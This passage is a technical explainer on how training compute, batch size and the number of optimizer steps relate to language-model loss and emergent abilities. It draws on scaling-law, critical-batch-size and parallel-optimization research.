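# Sequential Training Steps and Total Compute as Causes of New AI Capabilities

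## Total compute, batch size and training steps

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it by performing arithmetic on vast amounts of text, and they usually measure the size of a training run by the total amount of arithmetic, called training compute. Forecasters of AI progress rely on this measure, as do lawmakers who want to single out the most powerful models. But training improves the network through many thousands of small corrections, and each one starts from the state left by the previous one, so extra chips cannot carry them all out at once. Two runs can use the same compute and make very different numbers of corrections. The effect of this difference on the finished model's capabilities is far less settled than the popularity of the compute measure suggests.

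### One step of training

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. It computes these probabilities using its parameters, or weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, arranged in layers, that multiply and add up the signals passing through them. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. If the model gave the true next token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is small. The average over unseen text is the pretraining loss. For example, a loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% for the right token.

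Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many chips, divides training into three operations. A forward pass runs text through the model's layers to produce predictions. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Finally, the optimizer moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This completes one optimizer step, and the next forward pass cannot start without the updated parameters.

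Developers update the model once per batch, using the gradient averaged over the batch's tokens. In recent large runs, a batch holds between 4 million and 60 million tokens, according to Hugging Face. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the right direction for the update. Past a point called the critical batch size, enlarging the batch saves few steps and mostly wastes compute.

### One compute total, many step counts

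Write *N* for the number of parameters, *B* for the batch size in tokens and *S* for the number of optimizer steps. The run then processes *D* = *B* × *S* training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2*N* operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, another 4*N*. Each token therefore costs 6*N* operations, each step costs 6*NB*, and the whole run costs

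*C* = 6 × *N* × *B* × *S* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. It leaves out a part of the cost that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, which is small for most large models.

Training compute depends on batch size and step count only through their product, the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, or twenty tokens per parameter (a common rule of thumb), takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whether the developer uses 500,000 steps or 50,000.

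The number of chips follows from a second formula, which the European Commission (2025) offers to companies that must estimate their training compute: chips × duration × peak speed × the share of that speed in actual use. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilization, the example works out like this:

| Batch (tokens) | Steps | Time per step | H100 chips | Length of run |
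|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 500,000 | 5 seconds | about 970 | 29 days |
| 40 million | 50,000 | 5 seconds | about 9,700 | 3 days |
| 40 million | 50,000 | 50 seconds | about 970 | 29 days |

All three rows come to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 670,000 chip-hours. The Commission's two methods, one based on chip-hours and the other on 6 × parameters × tokens, therefore give the same total for each row.

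The models that come out are unlikely to be equally good, though. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens*, fitted a formula for the final loss that has separate terms for batch size and for steps:

*L* = *E* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*B*^β + *c*/*S*^γ,

where *E* is a floor and the other letters are constants fitted to data. With the token budget fixed, a bigger batch shrinks one term and, by reducing the number of steps, swells another, so there is a best batch somewhere in between. It grows with the amount of data and does not depend on model size. For 2 trillion tokens Schaipp's fit puts it at about 6 million tokens, while a rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which Schaipp also lists, gives about 25 million. Both figures are extrapolations for a model of this size and should carry little weight individually. More useful is Schaipp's rule of thumb that the batch sizes wasting no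 more than 5% of compute span a factor of about four. Two runs whose batches differ tenfold cannot both fall inside that range.

Batch sizes have grown so much that some newer models train on far more data in fewer steps than earlier ones. According to Hugging Face's figures, Meta's first Llama model trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, which works out to roughly 350,000 steps. A later DeepSeek model trained on about 14 trillion tokens, ten times as many, but its batches of 60 million reduced the number of steps to roughly 233,000, a third fewer than Llama's.

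### Steps, hours and layers

Large batches let more chips work at once. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and runs the forward and backward passes on its own share of the batch. The chips then average their gradients over the network and all apply the same update. Hugging Face gives the example of a 4-million-token batch made of 1,024 sequences, on 128 chips that can each hold two sequences in memory. Each chip needs four rounds to complete the batch. With 512 chips, one round is enough, and the step takes about a quarter of the time. The update is the same, and the run still needs the same number of updates. Once each chip has only one sequence, data parallelism can use more chips only if the batch grows.

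It helps to be strict about the word "serial", because people use it for several quantities. One is the number of optimizer steps, *S*, which is part of the training recipe and doesn't change with faster hardware. Another is serial training time, the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, which more or better chips shorten. The last two rows of the table have the same number of steps, but their training times differ by a factor of ten.

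The work inside each step is also sequential, because the forward pass goes through the layers in order and the backward pass goes through them in reverse. Developers can spread one layer over several chips (tensor parallelism) or place different layers on different chips (pipeline parallelism), but layer 50 still can't start without the output of layer 49. The research group Epoch AI estimates the resulting delay in *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. It assumes 120 layers, two matrix multiplications per layer in each of the forward and backward passes, and 9 microseconds of communication delay after each multiplication. The shortest possible step is then 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or about 4.3 milliseconds. The steps in the example last a thousand times longer, so this delay is far from limiting their speed. But even with unlimited chips, 500,000 steps would take at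 least 36 minutes.

Kaplan and colleagues expected that developers with more compute would need "only a very small increase in serial training time", but their formula is for the number of training steps. The optimal number of steps, *S*, grows as compute, *C*, to the power 0.03, so a millionfold increase in compute calls for only about 1.5 times as many steps. Training time can grow by more than that, because larger models tend to be deeper and each step can take longer.

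Everything so far describes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict existing text. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and the optimizer makes those more likely. Writing an attempt is serial, because the model produces one token at a time, and it uses compute that 6*ND* does not include.

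### Emergence across models and within one run

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known definition of emergence in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They compared finished models and plotted test scores against training FLOP. On a set of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP and then rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP, five times as much compute, which is evidence against a universal compute threshold. They also note that many model families, including GPT-3, used the same number of training examples at every size. A larger model in such a family took no more steps than a smaller one unless its batch was smaller. Plots of this kind can therefore show that scale matters, but they contain almost no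 information about steps.

A phase transition, by contrast, happens to one model during one run. The standard example is the formation of induction heads, which are attention mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Attention is the part of the network that lets one position in a text draw on others. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a short window early in the run, just as the model became much better at using the preceding text, and the change left a visible bump in the loss curve.

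The literature uses "phase transition" loosely, both for sudden changes within a training run and, as Wei and colleagues do, for jumps across model sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, is clearer. It reserves "training-time phase transitions" for sudden changes within a run and ties any claim of emergence to a stated series of models and a stated measurement. It also warns that the choice of score can create an apparent jump. Wei and colleagues saw part of this effect on six tasks, where small models were already giving the right answers higher probability while their accuracy stayed near chance.

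*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the open Pythia models at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size, all trained for 143,000 steps. The ability to continue a repeated pattern appeared abruptly, at a step that varied with the starting point. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and some of the small ones never learned it. Tests of only the finished models would show an ability that large models have and small ones often lack. At least part of emergence across scale may therefore come from phase transitions that larger models reach before training stops.

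### Three hypotheses

Suppose two developers train the 100-billion-parameter model from the example on the same 2 trillion tokens, one in 500,000 steps and the other in 50,000.

If total compute determines when an ability appears, both models acquire it at the same point in their compute budgets. An ability that needs 3 × 10²³ FLOP appears a quarter of the way through each run, at step 125,000 in one and step 12,500 in the other, and the finished models have the same abilities. Anyone who applies a fixed FLOP threshold to future models assumes something close to this. Wei and colleagues were more cautious and wrote that no single measure captures every aspect of scale.

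On a rival view, the number of steps sets a separate limit that more compute cannot overcome. An ability that takes at least 100,000 updates to form could appear a fifth of the way through the longer run, but the 50,000-step model would finish without it, however many chips its developer had. A related argument is that the number of steps limits the size of training runs. At twenty tokens per parameter, a hundredfold increase in compute means ten times the tokens, and so ten times the steps unless the batch size grows. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph use similar reasoning in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) to derive a ceiling on what developers can train in a fixed time.

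The remaining possibility is that compute and steps both matter only through the loss they produce. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same pretraining loss scored about the same on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size and number of training tokens. On four of the harder benchmarks, including school and professional exam questions, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. If loss alone determines abilities, the 50,000-step model is less capable only to the extent that its loss is higher. A batch of 40 million that raised loss only slightly would reduce abilities only slightly. However, Du and colleagues varied model size and token count and did not compare batch sizes at fixed compute, so they did not test whether steps matter only through loss.

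Comparing the two models at equal compute could refute the first hypothesis. It would not distinguish between the other two, since both allow the 50,000-step model to do worse. To distinguish between them, the developer would have to keep training the 50,000-step model on fresh tokens, with the same large batch, until its loss matched that of the 500,000-step model. It should still have taken far fewer steps by then. If it lacked an ability that the other model had, steps would matter apart from their effect on loss. A single pair of runs would not be enough to show this, given how much the timing varied between random starting points in the Pythia models.

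*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) varied the number of sequences in a batch and recorded when induction heads formed. According to its fitted formula, when the batch is ten times larger, the heads form after about 2.3 times fewer steps but 4.3 times more tokens, which for a given model means 4.3 times more compute. This is inconsistent with the heads forming at a fixed compute total or after a fixed number of steps. It is consistent with the loss hypothesis, because larger batches also generally reach a given loss in fewer steps but more tokens.

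## Theory: how far parallel computation can replace sequential steps

Training with a larger batch takes fewer steps but more tokens. The number of extra tokens per step saved depends on how much the gradient varies between training examples and how quickly it changes as the weights move. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) derived a formula for this tradeoff, which most later work either uses or disputes. The formula implies that reaching a given loss takes some minimum number of steps, no matter how many chips are used. That minimum depends on the optimizer, though, and the proofs that parallel computation cannot beat step-by-step search apply to functions quite unlike the loss of a neural network.

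### Noise and curvature in one step

The exact gradient, *G*, is the average over all the text the training data could contain. Averaging over *B* independent examples estimates *G* with variance proportional to 1/*B*, so once the estimate is close to *G*, doubling *B* again changes it very little.

Even the exact gradient is reliable only near the current weights. If the weights move too far, they overshoot the bottom of a valley and climb the other side. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, and a matrix *H*, called the Hessian, holds the curvatures in all directions. For a step of size *ε* along a noisy gradient, the average loss afterwards is roughly

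*L* − *ε*|*G*|² + ½*ε*² × (*G*ᵀ*HG* + tr(*H*Σ)/*B*),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The gain grows in proportion to the step size and the penalty grows with its square. Noise leaves the gain alone, because errors cancel on average, but it adds to the penalty, because random movement across a curved surface tends to raise the loss.

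Choosing the best *ε* gives an improvement of

Δ*L* = Δ*L*max / (1 + *B*noise/*B*), with *B*noise = tr(*H*Σ) / *G*ᵀ*HG*.

*B*noise is the gradient noise scale. A batch of this size achieves half of Δ*L*max, the greatest improvement per step that any batch size can achieve. A batch a tenth as large achieves 9% of Δ*L*max, and one ten times as large achieves 91%. Δ*L*max depends only on the slope and curvature of the loss.

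If the curvature were the same in every direction, the noise scale would simplify to tr(Σ)/|*G*|², the total variance of the gradient divided by its squared length. McCandlish and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but they found that the full and simplified versions usually differ by a small constant factor, and the simplified version can be measured during training with almost no extra computation. They expected it to rise during training because the gradient shrinks while its variation between examples stays about the same. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *How AI training scales* (2018), concluded that complex tasks would make ever larger batches useful, "removing one potential limit to further growth of AI systems".

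### The exchange between steps and data

Suppose a run would take *S*min steps if its batches were so large that noise vanished. With a batch of *B*, each of those steps turns into 1 + *B*noise/*B* ordinary ones, since each makes that much less progress. The run therefore takes

*S* = *S*min × (1 + *B*noise/*B*) steps and *D* = *B* × *S* = *S*min × (*B* + *B*noise) tokens.

As the batch shrinks, *D* falls towards a minimum of its own, *D*min = *S*min × *B*noise. Then *S*/*S*min − 1 equals *B*noise/*B*, while *D*/*D*min − 1 equals *B*/*B*noise. Multiplying the two gives

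(*S*/*S*min − 1) × (*D*/*D*min − 1) = 1.

The critical batch size is *D*min/*S*min. It equals the noise scale if that stays constant during the run, and the run's average noise scale otherwise. Researchers estimate *S*min and *D*min by fitting the curve to training runs with different batch sizes. The curve can also be written as *S* = *S*min + *D*min/*B*, which is easier to calculate with.

A model that needs at least 100,000 steps and at least 200 billion tokens to reach some target loss has a critical batch size of 2 million tokens.

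| Batch (tokens) | Steps | Training tokens | Compute relative to the critical batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1,100,000 | 220 billion | 0.55 |
| 2 million | 200,000 | 400 billion | 1 |
| 20 million | 110,000 | 2.2 trillion | 5.5 |
| 200 million | 101,000 | 20.2 trillion | 50.5 |

At the critical batch, the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and tokens. A batch ten times larger saves 45% of the steps but uses 5.5 times the compute. If the developer also uses ten times as many chips, so that each step lasts as long as before, the run finishes in 55% of the time. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining steps by only 8% and multiplies the compute by nine. All four runs end at the same loss, although the one with the largest batch uses about 90 times as much compute as the one with the smallest, so total FLOPs do not determine the loss even for a single model.

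Because the noise scale rises during training, a developer could ease the trade-off by starting with small batches and enlarging them. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that the batch size should ideally grow with the square root of the noise scale. For a small image classifier, they predicted a gain of only about 4%. Their preliminary tests showed somewhat larger gains, including a lower minimum number of steps, which the theory does not explain. They suspected that the schedule helped because it also raised the learning rate gradually.

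The derivation is rough, and McCandlish and colleagues refer to its "many unfounded assumptions". It treats the loss as quadratic, picks the best step size for each batch and maximizes the immediate gain from each step. That last rule works badly when followed literally. When they looked for the best step along a nearly exact gradient, progress became very slow after a few updates, probably because a few steep directions dominated. The formula still fitted most of their runs well, on tasks from image recognition to Atari games, so it is best understood as an empirical curve with a plausible explanation.

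### What sets the minimum number of steps

The formula has a minimum step count but doesn't explain its size. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, studied a simplified loss that does, the noisy quadratic model. The loss is a bowl with a different curvature in each direction, and every gradient carries random noise. Let *h* be the curvature in one direction, *c* the noise variance of a single example and *α* the learning rate, which multiplies the gradient in each update. After *t* steps of plain gradient descent, the expected loss in that direction is

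(1 − *αh*)²ᵗ × starting loss + [1 − (1 − *αh*)²ᵗ] × *αc* / (2*B*(2 − *αh*)).

During training, the loss due to the starting point shrinks, while the loss due to gradient noise grows until it levels off. Batch size affects only the level that the noise loss reaches. A larger batch lowers that level, which allows a higher learning rate, up to a limit. If the learning rate *α* exceeds 2/*h*, where *h* is the curvature in the steepest direction, the weights overshoot the minimum by more with each step. A learning rate low enough to prevent this makes very slow progress in the flat directions.

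Zhang and colleagues gave their bowl 10,000 directions with curvatures 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10,000, similar to the pattern they estimated for an image-recognition network. With a learning rate of 1, the loss in the flattest direction shrinks by about 0.02% per step, so it takes about 23,000 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. No batch size reduces this minimum number of steps, which comes from the gap between the steepest and flattest curvatures.

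Momentum carries part of each update over into the next, which reduces the number of extra steps the gap causes. Successive gradients in a flat direction point the same way, so their effects accumulate. Carrying over 90% multiplies the effective learning rate there by ten, which cuts the 23,000 steps to about 2,300. The noise floor also rises tenfold, so the batch must be ten times larger to bring it back down. With small batches, momentum has no benefit, because noise already forces the developer to use a low learning rate, and raising that rate would have the same effect as adding momentum. Momentum therefore lowers the minimum number of steps but leaves the minimum number of tokens about the same, which raises the critical batch size (minimum tokens divided by minimum steps).

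Curvature-aware optimizers narrow the gap in curvature between the steepest and flattest directions by rescaling the gradient so that the weights move further in flat directions, a technique called preconditioning. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, does this crudely by dividing each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, while K-FAC uses a fuller approximation of the curvature. Dividing the gradient in each direction by the square root of the curvature would shrink the ratio between steepest and flattest from 10,000 to 100, and the 23,000 steps to about 230. It would also multiply the noise in the flattest direction by 100, so a developer needs large batches to get the full benefit. Newton's method divides by the full curvature, which removes the gap entirely but amplifies the noise even more.

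Other common techniques reduce only the effect of the noise. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, lowering the learning rate during training and averaging the weights over recent steps each reduced the number of steps needed with small batches, but neither helped with very large ones.

These predictions held up reasonably well on real networks. Zhang and colleagues trained five architectures on image and language tasks, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimizer and batch size. K-FAC had the largest critical batch size in every case, generally followed by Adam and then gradient descent with momentum. The differences were clearest in a small transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. The minimum number of steps therefore depends on the model, optimizer and target loss, and a better optimizer can lower it.

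Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, found the same kind of interaction with newer optimizers. They trained a small language model on 1.7 billion tokens with five optimizers, each retuned at every batch size. SOAP gave the lowest loss with batches of up to 1 million tokens, but Shampoo did better at 2 million. Both are preconditioners that treat each weight matrix as a whole. The differences in loss were small, at most about 0.02. Dang and colleagues also proved that on some noisy quadratics, plain gradient descent beats Newton's method when each batch is a single example but does worse when one batch holds all the data, even if both use their best settings.

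In their most informative experiment, they switched a run from batches of 128,000 tokens to 2 million but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions. For switches made during most of the run, keeping those updates removed between 35% and 59.5% of the resulting loss penalty, measured after a further 134 million tokens. Keeping the small-batch updates in 768 random directions instead changed the penalty by at most 3%. The effect disappeared for switches near the end of training. The experiment used only one rule for adjusting the learning rate, so part of the penalty may come from poor tuning. Still, the result supports the idea that a few steep directions limit how well large batches work.

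### When small batches waste data

Under the 2018 formula, smaller batches always use fewer tokens, so the most data-efficient batch would be a single token, as Schaipp points out. But in experiments with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the best batch is much larger.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found this problem when training models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. They held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, as many developers now do for most of a run. Early in training, smaller batches reached a given loss with fewer tokens, as the formula predicts. Later, larger batches needed fewer tokens. They replaced the formula with one in which token use first falls and then rises as the number of steps increases. The new formula implies that, for a given target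 loss, one batch size needs the fewest tokens, and that batches below a minimum size can't reach the target.

The noisy quadratic model offers a simple explanation. All of these runs used the same learning rate, and at a fixed learning rate the noise floor is inversely proportional to the batch size, so a small batch stops improving at a loss that a larger batch can get below. McCandlish and colleagues excluded this effect by assuming the best learning rate for every batch size. The fixed learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Schaipp's data included a search over learning rates for each batch size and still showed a best batch size well above one. The new formula still has a minimum number of steps. The old formula describes small batches poorly, which makes *D*min/*S*min an unreliable guide to the best batch size.

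### Many queries at once

Training with large batches uses extra chips to measure the gradient more accurately at one setting of the weights. The chips could instead try many settings at once, and theorists have studied whether any scheme of this kind can replace sequential steps.

*Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) measures an algorithm by its number of rounds, which others call its depth. In each round, the algorithm submits a set of queries, all chosen before it sees the answers to any of them. A query is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and the answer is the exact value and gradient of the function at that point. For a neural network, the point would be a complete setting of its *d* weights. The number of rounds does not include calculation between rounds. A method with few rounds could still be slow if it had long serial work between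 them, so *Closing the Computational-Query Depth Gap in Parallel Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) tracks that calculation separately.

The classic results concern convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and may have sharp creases, but whose local minima are all global minima. If the slope never exceeds a fixed limit, gradient descent gets within *ε* of the minimum in about 1/*ε*² rounds, so halving *ε* takes four times as many rounds. With one query per round, no algorithm can do much better on every such function until the number of rounds approaches the dimension *d*.

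Unlimited parallel queries would make the problem trivial, because an algorithm could lay a fine grid over the space and pick the best point after one round. A grid with ten values per dimension has 1,000 points in three dimensions but 10¹⁰⁰ in a hundred. Theorists therefore limit the number of queries per round to some fixed power of *d*, such as *d*² or *d*¹⁰.

Even with that many, rounds remain necessary. The argument goes back to Arkadi Nemirovski in 1994, and Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, explain it with the function

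*f*(*x*) = the largest of (*v*ᵢ · *x* − *iγ*), for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*,

on a ball of radius one. The *v*ᵢ are random directions at right angles to one another, and the algorithm does not know them. The constant *γ* is small. To get close to the minimum, which is at or below −1/√*N*, the algorithm has to move against all *N* directions at once. But the gradient at any point reveals only the direction that currently gives the largest value.

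In a space of very high dimension, guesses made without knowing *v*ᵢ will almost certainly all be nearly perpendicular to it, even if a round contains *d*¹⁰ of them. The offsets *iγ* ensure that an undiscovered direction further down the list never gives the largest value. So each round reveals at most one new direction, however many queries it contains. After *N* − 1 rounds the last direction is still unknown, and the algorithm remains about 1/√*N* above the minimum. Gradient descent already achieves this rate with one query at a time.

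Balkanski and Singer rediscovered essentially this construction and showed that parallel queries do not help substantially for up to about *d*^(1/3) rounds. Bubeck and colleagues extended this to about √*d* rounds by adding a "wall" to the function, which hides the directions from queries far from the centre. Beyond √*d* rounds, parallel queries do help. Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright had earlier developed a method that samples many nearby points at once to smooth out the creases, and Bubeck and colleagues found a faster one.

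More recent work drops the assumption of convexity. Finding the lowest point can then be intractable, so the goal becomes a stationary point, where the slope is below some small *ε*. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025) proved that even with parallel queries, smooth functions in high dimensions still require about 1/*ε*² rounds, the same as gradient descent. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) obtained a similar result, with about 1/*ε*⁴ rounds, for a class of functions that can have both sharp creases and local minima above the lowest point. But the same paper showed that in one dimension, parallel queries can divide the search interval more finely, so 1,023 queries per round need roughly a tenth as many rounds as one query per round.

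### How far the proofs apply to neural networks

In a space of 100 billion dimensions, one for each parameter of a large model, the guarantee in Bubeck and colleagues' theorem covers only several hundred rounds once its constants and logarithms are included. √*d* alone is about 316,000, and its closeness to the number of steps in some large training runs is a coincidence.

A more basic limitation is that these are worst-case results. They show that for any algorithm there is some function it cannot minimize quickly, and the functions in the proofs are designed so that an algorithm can learn about them only one piece at a time. Ordinary functions can be much easier. The gradient of a quadratic bowl changes at a constant rate in each direction, so *d* + 1 gradients are enough to work out all its curvatures and find the exact minimum. Without noise, the bowl on which plain gradient descent needs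 about 23,000 steps would take one round of 10,001 queries. Even if the loss were quadratic, the same method on 100 billion weights would require 100 billion gradients and a matrix with 10²² entries, so a number of queries that is "a fixed power of *d*" can be far more than any developer could run.

Neural network losses also violate the other assumptions. They are not convex, and the results for non-convex functions are about finding a point with a small gradient, which can lie on a plateau where the loss is still high. The algorithms in the proofs get information about the function only through queries, whereas a developer knows the model's architecture and can design an optimizer around it. The loss is an average over examples, which chips can process in parallel. Balkanski and Singer mention this as a special case in which parallelism is useful, and large-batch training relies on it.

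The theorems rule out a universal method for turning parallel computation into fewer sequential steps. Any method that works for neural networks has to exploit something particular about their losses, as preconditioning does. The theorems don't give a minimum step count for any real model or show that a particular ability needs a certain number of updates. The hard functions would be a good analogy for training if networks had to learn some features before they could start learning others. Whether they do is a question for theories of feature learning.

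### Bounds with separate terms for batch size and steps

Other theoretical work starts from a specific training algorithm and proves how well it must perform. Such a result is a guarantee, and the algorithm may do better. For gradient descent with noisy gradients, Zhou, Han and colleagues give the cost of reaching a slope of *ε* as about 1/*ε*² + *σ*²/*ε*⁴, where *σ*² is the noise variance. Averaging *B* examples divides *σ*² by *B*, which gives

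*S* ≈ 1/*ε*² + *σ*²/(*Bε*⁴).

This has the same form as the 2018 trade-off, *S* = *S*min + *D*min/*B*, but does not require a quadratic loss or greedy steps. The target in the theoretical result is a small slope instead of a low loss.

Islamov, Machacek and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Batch Size in Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods*, proved a bound on the loss itself, for a family of algorithms closely related to the recent optimizer Muon. With the number of training tokens fixed, the bound behaves differently in three ranges of batch size:

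| Batch size | Limit on the remaining excess loss | Effect of a larger batch |
|---|---|---|
| Small | proportional to 1/(*D*^(1/3) × *B*^(1/6)) | slow improvement |
| Intermediate | proportional to 1/*D*^(1/3) | none |
| Large | proportional to *B*/*D*, which is 1/*S* | loss rises because steps run short |

Islamov and colleagues recommend the largest batch size in the intermediate range, which lets the most chips work in parallel without raising the bound. This batch size grows as *D*^(2/3), so the number of steps grows as *D*^(1/3).

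Schaipp quotes another 2026 bound, by Shulgin and colleagues, in which the excess loss is at most a constant times 1/√*B* plus another constant times 1/√*S*. Schaipp's own fitted law has the same structure with adjustable exponents. Increasing the batch size *B* does not reduce the 1/√*S* term, which depends only on the number of steps *S*. For a given number of tokens *D*, the bound is lowest when batch size and steps are both proportional to √*D*.

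In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) showed that in linear regression, the critical batch size grows as *D* raised to a power between 0 and 1/2 when noise is the main source of error. The number of steps at that batch size therefore grows at least as fast as √*D*. They also argued that model size has little effect on the critical batch size, because once a network is wide enough, making it wider barely changes how it trains.

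A hundredfold increase in compute usually comes with a tenfold increase in tokens. For that increase, Islamov and colleagues' rule gives about 2.2 times as many steps, and Shulgin and colleagues' bound gives about 3.2 times as many. The regression result is consistent with anything from about 3.2 times to nearly ten times as many. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.03 implies an increase of only about 15% for the same growth in compute. In theory, then, scaling up requires longer serial training, but the number of steps grows more slowly than the number of tokens.

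The exact exponents are less certain. Dang and colleagues tested two learning-rate rules from Islamov and colleagues' work, one based on the bound and the other on that work's experiments. Both did worse than a rival rule across the larger batches tested. The bound also assumes that the gradient stays large as long as the loss is far above its minimum. In Islamov and colleagues' test on a 124-million-parameter model, this held well once the loss had dropped below 5. The assumption rules out long plateaus in the total loss, but a single ability can stall for thousands of steps while the total keeps falling, because the tokens that depend on that ability contribute only a small part of the average loss. A bound on total loss therefore doesn't limit how many steps such an ability takes to appear.

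## Experiments on how many steps a given loss requires

To find out how many steps a loss requires, researchers train the same model with many batch sizes and record the step at which each run reaches that loss. Shallue, Lee and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018) for a range of networks that are small by today's standards. At first, each doubling of the batch size halved the number of steps. Further doublings saved less and less, until increasing the batch size saved almost no steps.

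Kaplan and colleagues forecast in 2020 that the number of steps would hardly grow with compute. They reasoned that the critical batch size depended on the loss, so better models could use larger batches, and they expected developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models rather than on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then found that data should grow about as fast as model size, which led to the rule of twenty tokens per parameter. Steps can then stay constant only if the critical batch size grows in proportion to the data, but experiments since 2024 suggest that it grows roughly with the square root of the data.

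### Separating model size from data size

In their 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues used Adam to train five models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text. Their batches ranged from 64 to 16,384 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 33,000 to 8.4 million tokens. They trained each model on about twenty tokens per parameter with a batch of 256 sequences, and took the resulting loss as the target. Then they counted the steps it took to reach that loss with other batch sizes.

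Learning-rate schedules complicate these experiments. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces noise and loss, but they must plan the decline before they know how long the run will be. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the rate constant after a warm-up and evaluated a running average of recent weights. On a 151-million-parameter model, this did about as well as a conventional schedule.

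They fitted the 2018 trade-off, *S* = *S*min + *D*min/*B*, to the results. Their critical batch size is the largest batch at which a run needs no more than 20% extra steps compared with perfect scaling. The fits give these values:

| Parameters | Tokens in the reference run | Minimum steps | Critical batch (tokens) | Steps at that batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 1,290 | 380,000 | 5,100 |
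| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 1,750 | 490,000 | 7,700 |
| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 2,100 | 710,000 | 10,300 |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 2,460 | 970,000 | 12,800 |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 3,900 | 1.3 million | 21,000 |

From the top row to the bottom, data grows about 14-fold, while the minimum number of steps grows threefold and the number of steps at the critical batch size grows fourfold. The minimum is extrapolated to infinite batch size and depends somewhat on the fit. When Zhang and colleagues let the exponent on *B* vary, the largest model's minimum fell from 3,900 to about 3,400 steps.

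The definition of critical batch size matters more. Under McCandlish and colleagues' definition, which allows a run to use twice the minimum data, the largest model's critical batch would be about 5.7 million tokens instead of 1.3 million. Comparing critical batch sizes from different papers is risky unless the papers use the same definition.

Both model size and data grow in this table, so Zhang and colleagues also varied them separately. With data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, their fit gives a critical batch only 22% larger for a model ten times the size. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, ten times the data makes the critical batch almost three times as large. The fitted law is

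*B* = 22.91 × *D*^0.47,

with the batch in sequences of 512 tokens and the data in millions of tokens. The paper gives the unit of data as billions, but its own forecasts only work with millions. Some later texts quote a coefficient of 17.75, which is the same law with batch and data both in tokens. Using 22.91 with those units overstates the critical batch by 29%.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model's critical batch size changed little whether they enlarged the model by adding layers or by widening them. A deeper model takes longer per step, which adds to serial training time, and the results give no evidence that it makes up for this by needing fewer steps.

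For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, the law gives a critical batch of about 11 million tokens, or roughly 54 million by the 2018 definition. A run with batches of 40 million tokens would then need about 60% more tokens than one with batches of 4 million to reach the same loss. It would take about 80,000 steps, rather than the 50,000 needed to process 2 trillion tokens, but still far fewer than the 500,000 steps of the small-batch run. This calculation applies the law to about 80 times as much data as Zhang and colleagues' largest reference run, so it shows only the likely scale of the extra tokens needed.

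### Equal compute, different losses

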